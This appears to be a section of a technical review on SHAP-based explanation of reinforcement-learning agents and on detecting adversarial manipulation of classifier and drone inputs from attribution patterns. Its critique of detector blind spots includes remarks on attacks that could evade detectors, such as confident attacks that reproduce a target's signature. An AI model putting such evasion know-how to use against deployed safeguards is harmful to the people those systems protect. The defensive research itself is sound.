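Most earlier studies used software, such as KernelSHAP, that fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones. Suppose only the direction, "right", is known at the first junction. This method draws the distance from either sign on the route, so half the time the network receives "right, 2 miles", which neither sign shows. The network still returns an output, but training has not shaped it, and Beechey and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a change in behaviour measured in such an undefined state. SVERL's conditional payout avoids this by averaging only over visited states that match the known inputs. The only sign that points right is 10 miles from the goal, so the distance is 10.

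The 2025 paper also reports a reply, which it credits to Sundararajan and Najmi and to Janzing and colleagues, that independent replacement gives zero to any input the network doesn't use, whereas conditioning may not. For example, if a function returns its first input and ignores its second, but the two are correlated, conditioning gives the second some of the credit because knowing it helps to predict the first.

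Two versions of the car that drive identically on this route illustrate the disagreement. One network follows the arrow and ignores the distance, while the other ignores the arrow and turns right at 10 miles and left at 2. For a right turn, independent replacement gives the first network's direction input a value of 0.5 and its distance input 0, and the reverse for the second network. Conditioning gives each input 0.25 for both networks.

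The conditional values are useful for learning what information the car's choices reflect on its normal route, while the independent values are needed to learn what would happen if a vandal repainted the distance, because repainting it would not affect the network that follows the arrow. Beechey and colleagues answer that real networks use almost every input at least slightly, so inputs with no effect are rare. But a network that relies heavily on the arrow and slightly on the distance would still get equal conditional values for both. They note that SVERL works with either kind of value and leave the choice to the user, provided the user understands the assumption behind it.

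Conditioning is also hard to apply when inputs rarely repeat exactly. Matching states are easy to find in a puzzle, where the inputs take a few distinct values, but a robot's joint angle, recorded to many decimal places, may never repeat. Then even one known input identifies the present state, so every non-empty coalition gets the full output as its payout and all inputs receive equal credit. A slightly altered image may match no visited state at all. To use the conditional payout on such data, we have to model which values occur together instead of looking up exact matches.

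### Learning the payouts and the values

Beechey and colleagues reached about the limit of exact calculation with Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board, which has 16 inputs, 65,536 coalitions and roughly 175,000 states. Even there, they estimated the return payouts from simulated games. Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL (November 2025) trains one network to predict SHAP values and another to supply the payouts. For an action, it works in three steps.

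1. Train a payout network. It receives a state in which a marker value that never occurs in the game overwrites the absent inputs, and it learns to reproduce the probability that the full policy gives to the action. It can't do so exactly, because states that agree on the known inputs become identical once the marker covers the rest. Under a squared-error loss, its best answer is their average, weighted by how often the agent visits them, which is the conditional payout.
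2. Train a Shapley network. It receives the complete state and the action, and returns one value per input. Each training step draws a coalition C, with the same weights as KernelSHAP, and adjusts the network so that the values of the inputs in C add up more nearly to v(C) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition.
3. Correct the total, by adding to each of the network's n values φ̂ᵢ an equal share of what is missing:

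φᵢ = φ̂ᵢ + (1/n) · ( v(all) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ⱼ )

After training, one pass through the Shapley network produces the explanation for a state. The payout network trains on the marker value from the start and learns to treat it as missing information, so the marker avoids the usual trouble with placeholders.

Predictions of return use the same steps. Expected returns take more work because every pair of a state and a coalition defines a slightly different policy with its own return. Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states has 256 × 53 = 13,568 such pairs. FastSVERL covers them all with one more network, which takes the state to explain and the coalition as extra inputs. This network can learn from new games or from games stored during the agent's training. Stored games gave faster convergence, but they help only if they include the states that the altered policies reach.

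### Tests where the true values are known

In Mastermind the agent has to guess a hidden code of letters. After each guess it receives a position clue (the number of correct letters in the right place) and a misplaced clue (the number of correct letters in the wrong place).

Beechey and colleagues had already used a small version of Mastermind to compare SVERL's three explanations. The code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent loses 1 point for every wrong guess. If it guesses AA and gets a position clue of 1, it knows that the code is AB or BA. The clue has a large positive value for the next action and for the return, because it narrows the choice. Its value for the prediction is strongly negative, because with two codes left the agent can expect to lose another half point, while a clue of 0 would have left only BB and no further loss.

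FastSVERL's main test uses the same codes but allows only two guesses. Each guess takes up four inputs, two for the letters and two for the clues. Beechey and Şimşek compared the networks' results with exact values over all 53 states, in 20 runs. The payouts for actions, the payouts for returns and the Shapley values for returns all ended with a mean squared error below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, where probabilities range from 0 to 1 and returns from −2 to 1. This is accurate enough to identify the important inputs but not always to rank inputs of similar importance. A Shapley network trained on approximate payouts was also less accurate than one trained on exact payouts, so errors accumulated along the chain.

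The largest Mastermind game checked against exact values has 15 inputs and over 100,000 states. The check covers only actions and predictions, and the errors became small there too.

Updating the networks while the agent was still learning worked less well. With one or two network updates for each agent update, the error jumped whenever the policy changed quickly. Ten or more network updates kept the error fairly low.

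A variant of the method drops the payout network. At each training step it picks one random visited state that matches the known inputs and uses the policy's output there as the payout. A single pick may be far from the average, but the errors average out over many steps. For actions in the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact payouts. For returns it saved little time, because most of the time goes to training the return network. The variant looks for exact matches among stored states, so it has the same problem with continuous sensors unless another model supplies the matches.

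### Tests where nobody can check the values

Beechey and Şimşek then trained the networks on much larger games, with four-letter codes from a three-letter alphabet. The table gives the final training loss of the Shapley network for each quantity, averaged over 10 runs.

| Guesses allowed | Inputs | States, at least | Loss, action | Loss, prediction | Loss, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 0.0013 | 0.157 | 0.158 |
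| 5 | 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 0.0010 | 0.177 | 0.633 |
| 6 | 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 0.0019 | 0.170 | 0.757 |

For actions, the Shapley network needed between 0.7 and 0.8 million updates in all three Mastermind games, although the number of states grew more than 6,000-fold. In a separate grid world with up to several dimensions, by contrast, the number of updates needed rose with the number of states and hardly changed with the number of inputs. Perhaps a trained Mastermind agent visits only a tiny part of its state space, so the networks have to learn far fewer states than the game contains. Beechey and Şimşek counted updates but did not record computing time, so their results do not show how many hours the method saves over KernelSHAP.

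The losses also do not measure accuracy, because the Shapley network's loss measures only how well it fits the payout network, which may itself be wrong. The columns are not comparable with each other. With six guesses, returns range from −6 to 5, which inflates a squared error. The action loss averages over 81 possible guesses, most with a probability near zero, so even a network that always returned zero would have a loss of at most about 0.025.

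Beechey and Şimşek had no true values to compare against, so they looked at whether an explanation made sense. In one game with six guesses, the agent had played AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and was about to play CCCB, the correct code. Guesses two to four had the largest values and the first guess was neutral. Beechey and Şimşek considered this logical because the later guesses reveal that the code consists of one B and three Cs, which in their view makes the first guess redundant.

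Under the rules of the game, the first clue is not redundant. The clues to guesses two to four leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and only the clue to AACA, one letter in the right place and none misplaced, rules out CCBC. The neutral value could still be right, because the agent kept C in third place in every later guess, and a conditional payout can recover the first clue from those guesses. It could also be an approximation error. Exact values would show which explanation is correct, but a game with 36 inputs is too large to compute them.

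Similarly, the 2023 paper explained why a simulated taxi's row mattered more to its return than its column, in a game small enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. The explanation seemed reasonable, but in 2025 Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values.

*GRAIL* (2026), which trains a one-pass network with the same kind of objective for time-series models, gives another reason for caution. The network runs about 1,000 times faster than the exact calculation and is competitive with it on real, structured data, but it is less faithful on synthetic data with little signal.

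### Images, people and patterns of behaviour

Beechey and Şimşek did not test any agents that observe images or run a user study, though they call user studies essential. The drone's depth images would be a far larger problem than any of these games because each pixel is an input.

Qian and colleagues (November 2026) explain agents that play from images, using SVERL's conditional payout, but they assign Shapley values to the 16 compressed numbers instead of the pixels, and these numbers have no names. Their results are easier to read for a lunar lander with eight physical inputs, where vertical speed had the largest influence under all three training algorithms. They also ran a study in which 50 people received the values of a few of the 16 numbers in *Ms. Pac-Man*, along with a decision tree that imitates the agent, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The study measured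 how well people could follow the tree and how far they trusted it, but did not test whether SHAP values help anyone to understand the agent.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, raise a different limitation. Some faults exist only as patterns, such as a music service that answers 10% of requests with the same song. Each choice may be reasonable on its own, so explaining a single choice does not explain the fault. They propose, but have not implemented, replacing the return in SVERL's payout with a measure of how strongly the agent shows the pattern, so that Shapley values would divide the pattern among the inputs.

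## Image classifiers: detecting manipulated inputs from SHAP values

An attack that changes a network's output also changes the sum of its SHAP values, but a detector can't rely on that sum because the output also varies across normal inputs. It has to find a difference in how the SHAP values are distributed among the input features. Researchers developed this method on classifiers, mostly of small images, before they applied it to agents.

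### How manipulation changes the division of credit

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model, the sum of each input xᵢ times its weight wᵢ. If background data replace absent inputs independently, the SHAP value of input i is

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the input's average in the background data. Suppose the model has one strong input, with a weight of 1 and a value of 0.5, and a hundred weak inputs, with weights of 0.05 or −0.05 and a value of 0. The background is zero for every input. The strong input then gets all the credit for the output of 0.5.

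An attacker with ε = 0.05 who wants to lower the output moves every input by 0.05 against the sign of its weight. The strong input falls to 0.45. Each weak input now contributes −0.05 × 0.05 = −0.0025, and the hundred together contribute −0.25. The output drops to 0.20. The weak inputs now account for 0.25 of the 0.70 total absolute attribution, or 36%, up from zero.

| | Strong input | Weak inputs together | Output | Weak inputs' share of absolute attribution |
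|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Attack with ε = 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 36% |
| Random changes of 0.05 to the weak inputs | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 33% |

In the last row, half of the weak inputs happen to move with their weights and half against them. Their contributions cancel and the output stays the same, but their share of the absolute attribution rises almost as much as under attack. A large share therefore shows only that many weak inputs have moved away from the background. The attack differs from this noise in that all hundred contributions are negative. Real inputs also rarely sit exactly at their background values, so weak inputs have some share even in normal observations, and a detector has to learn from examples how much is usual.

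In a linear model, an input's SHAP value changes only if that input changes. In a non-linear network, it can also change when another input does. For example, if the output is 10 · max(0, a + b − 1) and the background is again zero, then a = 1 and b = 0.05 give an output of 0.5. Neither input produces any output alone, so each gets a SHAP value of 0.25. If an attacker lowers b to 0, the output and both SHAP values fall to 0, although a has not changed. Deep networks contain thousands of units that switch on and off like this, so a small alteration can shift credit between inputs that the attacker barely changed. A successful attack on a classifier also changes the predicted class, so the SHAP values for the prediction then explain a different output.

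Experiments with other attribution methods found shifts of this kind in real networks. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that attacks often produce high attributions for a small fraction of the inputs, which are responsible for the changed output. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. This drop is the pixel's marginal contribution when it joins last, one of the many that its Shapley value averages. In most attacked images, the contributions were more widely spread than in a typical normal image. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into regions where the network's decision is unstable. They could detect many attacks by setting a threshold on the spread, without training a second neural network.

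### Signatures from the last hidden layer

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) introduced the method that researchers later used on agents. It builds on Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust and non-robust features. A robust feature, such as a car's wheels, changes only with large alterations to the image. Non-robust features are patterns that help the classifier but look random to people, and tiny alterations can change them. An attacker limited to tiny alterations has to work through the non-robust features, so Fidel and colleagues expected SHAP to give these features more of the credit for the classification when an image had been manipulated.

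They therefore used DeepSHAP to compute SHAP values for the neurons in the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, where each neuron responds to a high-level feature. Each neuron got one value for each of the ten classes. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, has 64 neurons in this layer, so each image produced 640 values. Their classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 128, so each image produced 1,280. They called this list the image's signature.

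In one example, Fidel and colleagues altered a photograph of a car until the classifier labelled it a cat. The signatures of normal cars have five distinctive neurons, which push towards "automobile" and "truck". The altered car's signature kept two of these and gained some of a group of neurons typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues suggest that the two it kept represent robust features of cars and the other three non-robust ones, but they call this speculation.

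The detector is a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 16 neurons that takes the signature and returns a score. This design suits a list of values with no spatial layout, though it later failed on the drone's pixel-by-pixel SHAP values. For the photographs, Fidel and colleagues trained it using 19,463 normal images and 10,134 manipulated ones. They chose the attack method, the maximum size of the change and the target class at random for each manipulated image, and kept the image only if the classifier assigned it to the target class. The attacks included the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label.

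They measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen manipulated image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.966 for the photographs and 0.967 for the digits. To imitate an unknown attack, they then left out one combination of attack method and distance measure at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. The AUC barely changed, at 0.965 for the photographs and 0.973 for the digits. This is easier than detecting an entirely new kind of attack, because the training data usually still included a close relative of the missing one, such as the same iterative method with a different distance measure.

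### Attacks that the signatures miss

At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector caught a large share of the images from most attacks, but not from all. The AUC over a mixture of attacks can be high even if the detector fails on one of them. If the detector had an AUC of 0.99 on 95% of the manipulated images and did no better than guessing on the other 5%, the overall AUC would still be about 0.966.

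Fidel and colleagues do not explain the weak cases, but Yang and colleagues found a likely cause. The Carlini and Wagner attack has a confidence setting, which controls whether the classifier only just picks the wrong label or is nearly certain of it. Yang and colleagues' measure of spread worked on images near the decision boundary but did badly when the attacks had mixed levels of confidence, as did several detectors by other researchers. An altered image starts out almost identical to the original, and its representation moves further from the original's with each layer. By the end of the network, a car image altered by a confident attack has a representation much like that of a real cat.

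The penultimate layer is close to the end of the network, so a signature computed there is exposed to this problem. If an attack reproduces the neuron outputs of a typical cat, it also reproduces the signature, and the detector misses the attack. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by also attributing neurons in the middle layers, where traces of the original image remain. Their extended method handled attacks of mixed confidence much better.

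It is also unclear how much the SHAP values helped the detector. The classifier computes its ten outputs from the 64 neurons alone, so the 640 SHAP values contain no information that the 64 neuron outputs lack. SHAP weighs each neuron's departure from its average by its effect on each class, which may well make the detector's task easier, but Fidel and colleagues did not test this by training the same detector directly on the neuron outputs. Other researchers had already built detectors that use neuron outputs, and some detectors for agents also work without attributions.

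The normal test images may also have been unusually easy. Fidel and colleagues tested the photograph detector on 9,339 of them. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and their classifier labels 93.39% of them correctly, so they seem to have left out exactly the images that it misclassified. The signatures of misclassified normal images probably resemble those of manipulated images more than other normal images' signatures do.

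Fidel and colleagues did not test attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. They left these to future work, saying they are not trivial because the SHAP computation is not differentiable. But when a layer feeds directly into the class scores, each SHAP value is close to the product of a weight and a neuron's output, which an attacker can differentiate.

### Attribution fingerprints for network traffic

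Two systems from 2025 apply SHAP values to classifiers of other kinds of data. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, protect a classifier that labels the traffic of household and industrial devices as benign or malicious. An attacker wants to alter malicious traffic so that it passes as benign. The classifier has 39 inputs, such as packet sizes, the time between packets and the protocols in use. DeepSHAP gives each input a value, and the list of 39 values is the fingerprint.

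Sharma and colleagues' detector needs no examples of manipulated traffic. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Because it was trained on fingerprints of unaltered traffic, it rebuilds those accurately and unusual ones badly. It raises an alarm when the squared rebuilding error exceeds 0.02, the 99th percentile of the errors on unaltered validation data. The table gives its mistakes per 10,000 records of each kind, next to those of a comparison model that the paper describes as adversarially trained. The DeepFool attack searches for the smallest change that will flip the label.

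| | False alarms | Missed, fast gradient sign | Missed, iterative attack | Missed, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP autoencoder | 45 | 52 | 0 | 96 |
| Comparison model | 265 | 1,023 | 790 | 3,351 |

The fingerprints shifted much as in the linear example, with inputs that hardly mattered before the attack receiving much of the credit after it. In unaltered traffic, the time between packets ranked 33rd of the 39 inputs, with about a thousandth of the importance of the top input. Under the fast gradient sign attack, it rose to second place, with half the importance of the top input. The average packet size rose from 22nd to 6th.

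Several details make the figures hard to rely on. The paper defines the fingerprints as coming only from traffic labelled malicious, so the 45 false alarms seem to concern unaltered attack traffic rather than the ordinary traffic that would make up most of a real network's load. The paper doesn't state the strength of the attacks. In its table of SHAP values, the DeepFool and fast gradient sign columns are identical for all 39 inputs, which two different attacks would not produce. The paper also describes the comparison model as trained on manipulated examples in one place and only on clean data in another, so it's unclear what the gap between the two models measures.

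The alterations may also be easier to spot than a real attacker's. Gradient attacks change all the inputs at once, and Sharma and colleagues do not describe checking whether real packets could produce the altered values. Under the iterative attack, the input for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, rose from 37th place to 10th. If the altered records combine values that never occur together in real traffic, an autoencoder trained directly on the 39 inputs might catch them too. The paper does not include that comparison.

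Even if the 0.45% false alarm rate is accurate, it matters when attacks are rare. If one record in a thousand were manipulated, fewer than one alarm in five would be real.

### A radio defence that uses SHAP after detection

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, defend a classifier of radio signals. A transmitter encodes information by varying a radio wave, and the classifier identifies which of 11 encoding schemes, called modulations, a signal uses. Each signal has two numbers at each of 128 points in time. In their defence, SHAP-AFT, a separate network detects the attack before the defence computes any SHAP values. The defence has three stages.

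1. Detect. A neural network reads the raw signal and returns a score, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as an attack. Signals that pass go straight to the ordinary classifier.
2. Locate. Dong and colleagues take 330 signals whose modulation they know and which have suffered the same attack. They compute the SHAP values for the correct modulation and add them up over the signals, which gives one number for each of the 128 points. The points with the most negative totals are the ones that most mislead the classifier.
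3. Repair. They delete those points from the attacked signals and retrain the classifier briefly on 2,000 attacked signals with the same points missing.

The detection network wrongly flagged about 3% of unaltered signals. It caught nearly all signals altered by medium- and high-strength projected gradient attacks, a variant of the basic iterative method. It did less well on the Carlini and Wagner attack and on weaker attacks in general. These figures are not evidence that SHAP values can be used to detect manipulated inputs.

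As the attack strength rose from 0 to 0.025 and then 0.1, the total SHAP values for the 128 points fell and more of them turned negative. A defender cannot easily use this change to detect an attack, because the values explain the output for the correct modulation, which is unknown for an incoming signal. The second stage therefore uses the labels of the 330 known signals and deletes the same points from every attacked signal. This depends on the known signals being subject to the same attack as the unknown ones.

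Used as a repair, the method raised classification accuracy at an attack strength of 0.1 by about 25% for the fast gradient sign method, 51% for the basic iterative method and 34% for the projected gradient attack, compared with the undefended classifier. Retraining without deleting any points gave clearly lower accuracy, which suggests that the deletion helps. Dong and colleagues did not try deleting the same number of points at random, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the points by SHAP value. With only 40 known signals instead of 330, accuracy was almost unchanged up to a strength of 0.075 and fell by 8.69% at 0.1.

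### Unfamiliar inputs without an attacker

All SHAP-based detectors rely on manipulation shifting an input's attributions. They have to infer manipulation from such a shift, but unmanipulated inputs can produce shifts too. In the linear example, a hundred weak inputs that differ from the background for any reason, such as new lighting, receive a share of the credit.

*Explanation Shift* (2023) proves, without assuming an attacker, that if a model's predictions on new data are distributed differently from its predictions on the training data, then its Shapley values are too. This follows from efficiency, since identical Shapley values would give identical predictions. The converse is false. Suppose a model adds two inputs, and in the new data the first is always higher by 1 and the second lower by 1. The Shapley values of both inputs shift while the output stays the same, so a detector could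 raise an alarm when the model's predictions had not changed.

Other researchers use this effect to detect unfamiliar data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) trains a classifier to tell the SHAP values of a new dataset from those of familiar data. This is nearly the same design as that of Fidel and colleagues, but with ordinary new data in place of attacks. *GAIA* (2023) detects unfamiliar images from gradient-based attributions, which are noisier and have more outliers on such images. Because these methods succeed on data that nobody has tampered with, unusual attributions are not proof of tampering.

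In *Using Explainability To Detect Adversarial Examples*, Amosy (2019) tested an attack detector directly on unfamiliar images. The detector has a separate model for each class, trained to recognise what the pixels' SHAP values normally look like for that class. The counterexamples were explanations of wrong labels, such as why a network might have called a photograph of a car a dog, which should look abnormal and can be produced without an attack. A second version of the detector also trained on images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Against small alterations, the detectors typically reached an AUC above 0.9, compared with about 0.7 for earlier methods. Amosy left out MNIST because Carlini and Wagner had shown it to be a poor test of defences, a criticism that also applies to half of Fidel and colleagues' results.

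Amosy then took the detectors for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs and, without changing them, gave them unmanipulated pictures of house numbers. The detectors distinguished these from familiar photographs with an AUC of 0.86. In the reverse test, with photographs given to a classifier of house numbers, the AUC was 0.81. Specialised detectors of unfamiliar images had reached 0.96 and 0.91. Amosy presents the result as a promising extra use, but it also means that a system meant to report attacks will usually rate an unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a familiar one.

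Amosy does not report a threshold for these images, so the AUC cannot be converted into a false alarm rate. House numbers also differ from animals and vehicles about as much as test images could, so a milder change, such as fog in a familiar scene, might shift the attributions less. Neither the signature detector nor the fingerprint detector was tested on even a mild change, since the normal inputs in their tests came from the same datasets as those in training. The autoencoder is probably the more prone to false alarms of the two, because it flags whatever differs from its training data. Adding a new type of device to the network could be enough to trigger it. A designer could add unfamiliar but unmanipulated inputs to the normal training examples, which would lower false alarms on those kinds of input but perhaps cause the detector to miss some attacks.

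## A simulated drone: computing a SHAP value for every pixel

The signature and fingerprint detectors in the previous section take lists of between 39 and 1,280 SHAP values as input. Hickling and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent, the simulated drone from the first section. Its observation contains 163,840 pixels, so computing a SHAP value for each one takes far longer and gives the detector a much larger input.

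### The agent and its obstacle-avoidance aid

The drone flies in AirSim, a simulator that runs with a video game engine. A simulated laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. Software projects the measured points onto a flat image and fills the gaps by interpolation to make depth images. The policy receives five depth images at a time, each with 32,768 pixels. A nine-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across each image, extracts features, and a recurrent layer with 48 outputs combines them over time. A separate layer processes the goal's bearing and distance, and the final layers merge its output with the recurrent layer's to produce an action.

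Hickling and colleagues trained the agent with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method for continuous outputs. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return of each action, and adjusts the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns. To reduce crashes during training, they added an artificial potential field. Separate code adjusts the policy's action by adding a pull towards the goal and a push away from each obstacle within 3 metres. The push is strongest when the obstacle is almost straight ahead and fades to zero when it is directly to one side. With this aid, training took 1,500 episodes instead of 1,750.

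On a validation course, the drone reached its goal in 80% of runs without the aid and in 97% with it.

### How far the attack turns the drone

Hickling and colleagues altered only the depth images. At small ε, a single step of the fast gradient sign method changed the agent's decisions too little, so they repeated the step. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the agent's decision by 33%. Raising ε and the number of steps increased the success rate up to a limit of 61.1%.

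They then placed the drone at five distances from an obstacle, with the goal at seven bearings from −30° to 30°, and attacked with an ε of 1 (presumably 1/255 of the pixel range) for 20 rounds. The table gives the change in yaw rate. The policy can command at most 45 degrees per second in either direction, so the largest possible change is 90 degrees per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Change in yaw rate, degrees per second |
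|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0 at all seven bearings |
| 1.5 m | 0 at −30° and −20°, 61.5 to 63.0 at the other five |
| 2.0 m | 52.8 to 53.4 |
| 2.5 m | 26.7 to 32.4 |
| 3.0 m | 21.0 to 26.4 |

The effect grows as the drone approaches an obstacle, and the goal's bearing hardly matters, apart from the two zeros at 1.5 metres. Hickling and colleagues attribute the growth to the drone turning harder when it is close to an obstacle, which leaves the attacker a larger decision to change.

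At 1 metre the attack has no effect at any strength tested. The paper suggests that a small alteration can't overcome an image that the obstacle fills. The effect could also be exactly zero because the policy's output is already at the sharpest possible turn, so firmly at the limit that the gradient is zero at every pixel. The attack would then return the image unchanged, however large ε is. The difference matters for a detector, because in the second case the "manipulated" image is identical to the normal one.

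A single attack poses little danger because the drone recovers and continues towards its goal. Hickling and colleagues therefore started attacks at random moments on the validation course and sustained each one for five time steps. Under these attacks, the drone finished the course 35% of the time.

They describe this as a drop of 45 percentage points, which implies a baseline of 80%, the unattacked rate without the obstacle-avoidance aid. The unattacked rate with the aid was 97%, but the attacked runs apparently did not have the aid, so part of the 62-point difference between 97% and 35% would come from removing it. They do not report attacked runs with the aid, which might well have done better than 35%. The formula for the aid's push reaches 3 in the units of the policy's output, which never exceeds 1.5, so the aid could override a turn induced by the attacker when the drone is close to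 an obstacle.

Hickling and colleagues also do not compare the attack with random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the fall comes from the attacker's choice of direction. They do not report how many runs the percentages are based on.

### DeepSHAP step by step

Hickling and colleagues used DeepSHAP to explain the drone's decisions pixel by pixel. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the current input with its activations on a reference input, then traces the difference in output back through the layers.

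1. Run the network on the present observation and on one stored observation, and record every neuron's value in both runs. The stored observation is the reference.
2. Give each connection a multiplier, which is the change in the receiving neuron per unit of change in the sending one. In a layer that only adds up weighted inputs, the multiplier is the weight.
3. At each non-linear function, divide the difference in its output by the difference in its input. This is the rescale rule.
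4. Work backwards from the yaw output. For each pixel, multiply the multipliers along every path to the output and add up the results.
5. Multiply each pixel's total by the difference between its present and its reference value. This is the pixel's contribution relative to that reference.
6. Repeat for every stored observation and average the contributions.

In symbols, the rescale rule gives a non-linear function with input z and output y the multiplier

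m = Δy / Δz = (y − y₀) / (z − z₀)

where z₀ and y₀ are its values in the reference run. If z hardly differs from z₀, the software uses the ordinary gradient, because dividing by a number close to zero is unstable.

In an example with invented numbers, a single neuron receives two pixels, a and b, computes z = 2a + b − 1, and returns y = max(0, z). Both pixels are 0 in the reference observation and 1 in the present one. From the reference run to the present run, z rises from −1 to 2 and y rises from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. Pixel a gets 2 × 2/3 × 1 = 1.33 and pixel b gets 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.67, which add up to the rise of 2 in y. If the yaw output adds 0.3 times this neuron's value, the chain in step 4 gives pixels a and b contributions of 0.4 and 0.2 to the yaw output.

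Multiplying each pixel's change by the gradient would not have given the right total. In this run the gradient of max(0, z) is 1, so the products are 2 and 1. They add up to 3 because the gradient doesn't account for the first unit of the rise in z, which only brought the neuron up to its threshold. Gradients also jump at the threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose output stays at zero until its input reaches 10. Just above 10, multiplying the gradient by the input suddenly assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the neuron's constant term. The rescale rule assigns the input only the small amount by which the output has risen. In a detector, jumps of that size in normal observations would look like tampering.

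### Where the approximation goes wrong

The values of 1.33 and 0.67 are not exact Shapley values. With only a known, z is 1 and the output is 1. With only b known, z is 0 and the output is 0. Averaging over the two orders in which the pixels can become known gives (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for a and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for b. The rescale rule gives the right total but divides it in proportion to the weighted changes, regardless of which pixel could have raised the output alone.

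The error can be larger. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network that returns the smaller of two inputs by computing a − max(0, a − b). If a is 3, b is 2 and both are 0 in the reference, the rescale rule credits b with the whole output of 2 and a with nothing. The exact Shapley values are 1 each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have risen. A drone that reacts to the nearest of several surfaces has to compute something similar. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed another rule, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative contributions to a neuron as two players and averages over their two joining orders. It gives the correct values in this example. It also did better than the rescale rule at identifying which pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another.

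The drone's recurrent layer, which lies between every pixel and the yaw output, is a further complication. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks, and Hickling and colleagues do not describe how their software passed contributions through this layer.

The averaging in step 6 was a later correction. In their 2017 version, Lundberg and Lee used a single reference, the average of the inputs. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) proved that for a non-linear model, the Shapley values with independent replacement are the average of the values computed against each stored observation. A single reference also hides some important pixels, because a pixel that equals its reference value always gets zero. Chen and colleagues showed this on a classifier of small colour photographs. With an all-black reference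 image, dark pixels received very little credit even where they were an important part of the object. With 1,000 randomly chosen training images as references, they received a large share. Hickling and colleagues used 30 stored observations, more than the five that sufficed for robots with at most 27 inputs, but nobody has measured how many are needed for depth images.

Unlike KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP makes the same small error every time it explains the same observation against the same background. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* classifies it as biased but free of random variation. This is probably the better kind of error for a detector, because a consistent distortion affects normal and manipulated observations alike, while random variation adds noise to both.

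Chen and colleagues also tested whether the values are useful despite the bias. They explained a model that recognises handwritten zeros, removed the 10% of pixels with the most positive or most negative values, and measured how far the prediction moved. Removing the pixels DeepSHAP picked moved the prediction further than removing those picked by KernelSHAP or LIME, and about as far as removing those picked by a much slower sampling method. The researchers caution that DeepSHAP lacks some guarantees of exact Shapley values, and can, for example, give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. They recommend it for finding faults and for suggesting what to investigate, and prefer exact methods or simpler models where the stakes are high.

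### What the pixel maps show

Hickling and colleagues mapped the pixels' SHAP values for the yaw rate in color, with red for a push to the right and green for a push to the left. In a typical map with a column ahead, the column's right side is mostly red and its left side mostly green, so each side supports passing the column on that side. Other structures and the horizon also stand out.

The maps are plausible, and they suggest that the policy responds to obstacles and not to some accidental feature of the simulator. They help with visual inspection, but a person can't easily work out the action from them, as Hickling and colleagues also point out. The yaw rate depends on the sum of all the values, so when a red area and a green area are similar in size, a viewer can't see which contributes more.

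A pixel's colour also depends on the stored observations used as background data. In Chen and colleagues' maps of handwritten zeros, the empty centre of the zero received credit because many other digits have ink there. An empty gap between two columns could get credit in the same way if the background data often show a surface at that position.

Hickling and colleagues didn't test the maps numerically. They could have replaced the pixels with the largest SHAP values and measured the change in yaw rate, as Chen and colleagues did with digits. Without such a test, the only evidence for the maps is that they look plausible.

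### Detectors that read the maps

Hickling and colleagues expected attacks to disturb the maps in a recognisable way. In a normal map, the large values should lie along the edges of obstacles. Under attack, the edges should lose importance and the pixels the attacker altered should gain some. The linear example in the previous section showed the same shift of credit from strong inputs to many weak ones.

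In a preliminary test, a fully connected network, the design Fidel and colleagues used on their signatures, reached 56% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. One likely reason is the size of the input. If the first layer had 256 neurons, as in the detector for classifiers, it would need about 42 million weights for an input of 163,840 pixels. The network would also have to learn separately what a disturbed edge looks like at every position in the image, because a column can appear anywhere.

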